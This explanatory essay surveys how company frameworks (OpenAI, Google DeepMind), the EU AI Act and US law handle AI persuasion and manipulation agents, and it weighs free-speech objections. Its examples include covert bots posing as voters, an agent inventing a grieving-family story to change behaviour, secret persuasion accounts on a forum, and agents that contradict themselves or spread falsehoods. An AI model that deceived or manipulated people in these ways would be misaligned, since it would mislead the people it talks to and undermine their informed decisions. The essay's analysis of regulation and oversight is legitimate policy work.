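OpenAI covers persuasion again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It defines three capability levels for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. So no persuasion score would automatically delay a model's release, though evidence of an influence operation could lead to an investigation.

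There is a reasonable case for relying on monitoring, because the known influence operations depended more on reach than on unusually persuasive text, and a laboratory test of a single conversation would not have predicted them. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and it misses anyone who runs an open-weight model elsewhere.

Google DeepMind went the other way. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April update, keeps it but labels it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The process works like this:

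1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs early-warning evaluations.
2. If the model passes an "alert threshold", which should trigger before the critical level, Google assesses how close it is and prepares a response. If the model still looks far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, Google adds safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before release.

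Google's framework doesn't specify how many people must change their minds, or by how much. Google may also consider whether competitors already offer the same capability with weaker safeguards when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the threshold would restrict it less as the whole industry approached it. The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, partly because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI's most likely reason for removing persuasion from its own framework is similar, so the two companies may disagree less about the danger than their frameworks suggest.

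*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes two measures Google uses. "Efficacy" is whether the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, and "propensity" is how often it tries manipulative tactics, with or without an instruction to do so. The research consisted of nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one subject didn't predict success in another, so a single persuasion score could miss a dangerous ability to manipulate people about a particular subject. Neither measure tests whether the model would give the next person a contradictory argument.

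### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using such a system, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
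- **Distortion of behaviour.** The aim or effect is to materially distort what people do by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- **Significant harm.** That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that the harm need not be intentional. They specifically mention harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests.

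A debunking agent that gives accurate evidence meets none of the ban's three conditions. If it instead used the invented story about a grieving family to get a child vaccinated against measles, the technique would be deceptive and might well impair an informed decision. But measles vaccination is not a significant harm, so the ban would probably still not apply.

Article 5(1)(a) also largely doesn't cover an agent that makes honest mistakes because its reasoning is unstable, even if someone acts on those mistakes and gets hurt. For example, a debunking agent misinformed people when it told them that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered, but it's hard to call that purposeful deception.

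A bot that poses as an ordinary voter and turns people against a candidate uses a deceptive technique, and its false identity impairs people's judgment of what it tells them. A regulator would also need to show that the bot caused people to make a different decision. That is hard when ballots are secret and when eight weeks of hidden argument barely moved opinions in Kalla's experiment. A changed vote also isn't a physical, psychological or financial injury, so the bot would be easier to prosecute if it steered people into a ruinous investment. The words "in particular" leave room for other kinds of harm, and a court might accept damage to a democratic process, but the text doesn't settle this.

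### Other European rules

The covert bot conflicts more clearly with Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The debunking agent must also comply, but labels hardly change how much an agent persuades people, so it should lose little by doing so. Article 50 does not require either agent to reveal its goal. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required political advertisements to identify their sponsor, and it could cover a campaign's bot.

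The code of practice for general-purpose AI models addresses the developers of the most capable models. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. This covers models that could distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. Signatories are supposed to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, so the lack of manipulation tiers in OpenAI's framework looks like a gap.

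The European rule closest to Sundaram and Alwar's concern is among the Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Annex III lists AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk if voters are directly exposed to their output. This covers a chatbot that argues with voters but not a campaign's back-office software. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, to perform consistently, and to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from their interaction with people.

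That could cover an agent that contradicts itself between chats or abandons a correct claim under pressure. It depends on how regulators and standards bodies interpret "perform consistently", which can also mean just keeping a steady error rate. An agent that gets 4% of its claims wrong every day performs consistently in that sense, even if the errors contradict one another. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027.

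### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the EU's AI Act, so the rules depend on the state, the medium and whether the agent is selling something.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The operator must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the communication, so the law might not cover a bot that hides what it is but makes only true claims. Operators who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable under this law, whatever the bot argues. The law probably would not have covered the secret accounts on r/ChangeMyView either, since they were trying to change opinions, not votes or purchases.

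Other states have disclosure rules that were written for commerce rather than political canvassing. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers that they are talking to a chatbot if they might otherwise be misled, and Utah requires businesses to answer truthfully when consumers clearly ask whether they are.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The month before, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in a fake version of Joe Biden's voice. Campaigns generally need a person's consent before they call a mobile phone with an artificial voice, and the call must identify who is responsible for it. The ruling also covers an honest agent that uses its own synthetic voice.

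The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI-generated voices does not cover text messages, the main way campaigns used persuasion agents in the 2026 midterms. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts automated texts, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited this to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and campaigns usually text numbers from voter lists. An FCC proposal from 2024 to require disclosure of AI-generated texts was also limited to autodialed ones. California's bot law covers public-facing websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover texts either. A voter's protection from an AI texting agent may therefore depend on the policies of the developer whose model the campaign uses.

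Sales agents face a stricter standard of accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A company can't excuse a false product claim by saying its chatbot wrote it. But the standard covers only the agent's claims, not the reasoning behind them, and it doesn't apply to political argument.

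### How few rules concern reliability

In the table, "reliability" covers accuracy as well as consistency, and "aim" includes how much harm the agent could do.

| Rule | Reliability | Aim | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | – | Yes | Yes, through the bans on deceit and impersonation |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Partly: false political information, expert review of some advice | Yes | Yes |
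| Google's usage policy | – | Yes | Partly |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | – | Yes | – |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | – | Yes | – |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | – | Yes | Partly, through deceptive techniques |
| AI Act, Article 50 | – | – | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Yes, possibly including consistency | – | Partly |
| EU code of practice | – | Yes | – |
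| California's bot law | – | Partly | Yes |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | – | – | Yes, and consent |
| US advertising law | Yes, claim by claim | – | Partly |

This emphasis is defensible, since most known cases of misuse involved a bad aim or a hidden identity. It is also practical, because a regulator can check whether a bot disclosed that it was a bot much more easily than whether it reasons well. But it leaves out the case Sundaram and Alwar had in mind, where the operator is open and well-meaning but the agent misleads people because nobody tested it.

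### The free-speech objection

Restrictions on persuasion agents also restrict the people who use them. A campaign that deploys an agent is engaging in political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost any other speech, and voters have an interest in hearing it. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it rejected the argument that a statement is unprotected merely because it is false. In 2024, a federal judge called a Californian law against deceptive AI-made election content "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and blocked most of it.

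Rules on accuracy would also require officials to decide which political claims are true, and officials have a stake in the answer. A ban does the least harm to candidates who can already afford canvassers and advertising. The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so OpenAI is free to ban campaigning, but its ban still takes a cheap tool away from honest candidates with little money.

One reply is that a machine has no right to free speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. But this reply is weak when the agent works for a campaign, because the campaign chose the message and is using the model to deliver it.

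A better reply is that most of these rules don't restrict what the message says. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld the requirement to disclose who paid, because voters can use that information to judge what they hear. A duty to identify an agent as an AI looks similar.

The experiments weaken this reply because the label that burdens speakers least also does the least to protect listeners. A government would therefore have to defend that label mainly by arguing that people are entitled to know what they are talking to. Disclosing the agent's aim and instructions protects listeners better, but it would force campaigns to publish their strategy, and courts would probably scrutinize such a requirement much more closely. Naming the sponsor and the goal, without the full prompt, might be a workable compromise.

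A consistency test might also raise fewer objections than an accuracy test. An auditor can check whether an agent's probabilities add up without deciding who is right about taxes or immigration, and the test treats every party's agent the same way. Testing would still be a burden, especially for small campaigns if they had to pay for it and couldn't rely on the developer's results. The test also wouldn't catch a propagandist whose false claims were consistent with each other.
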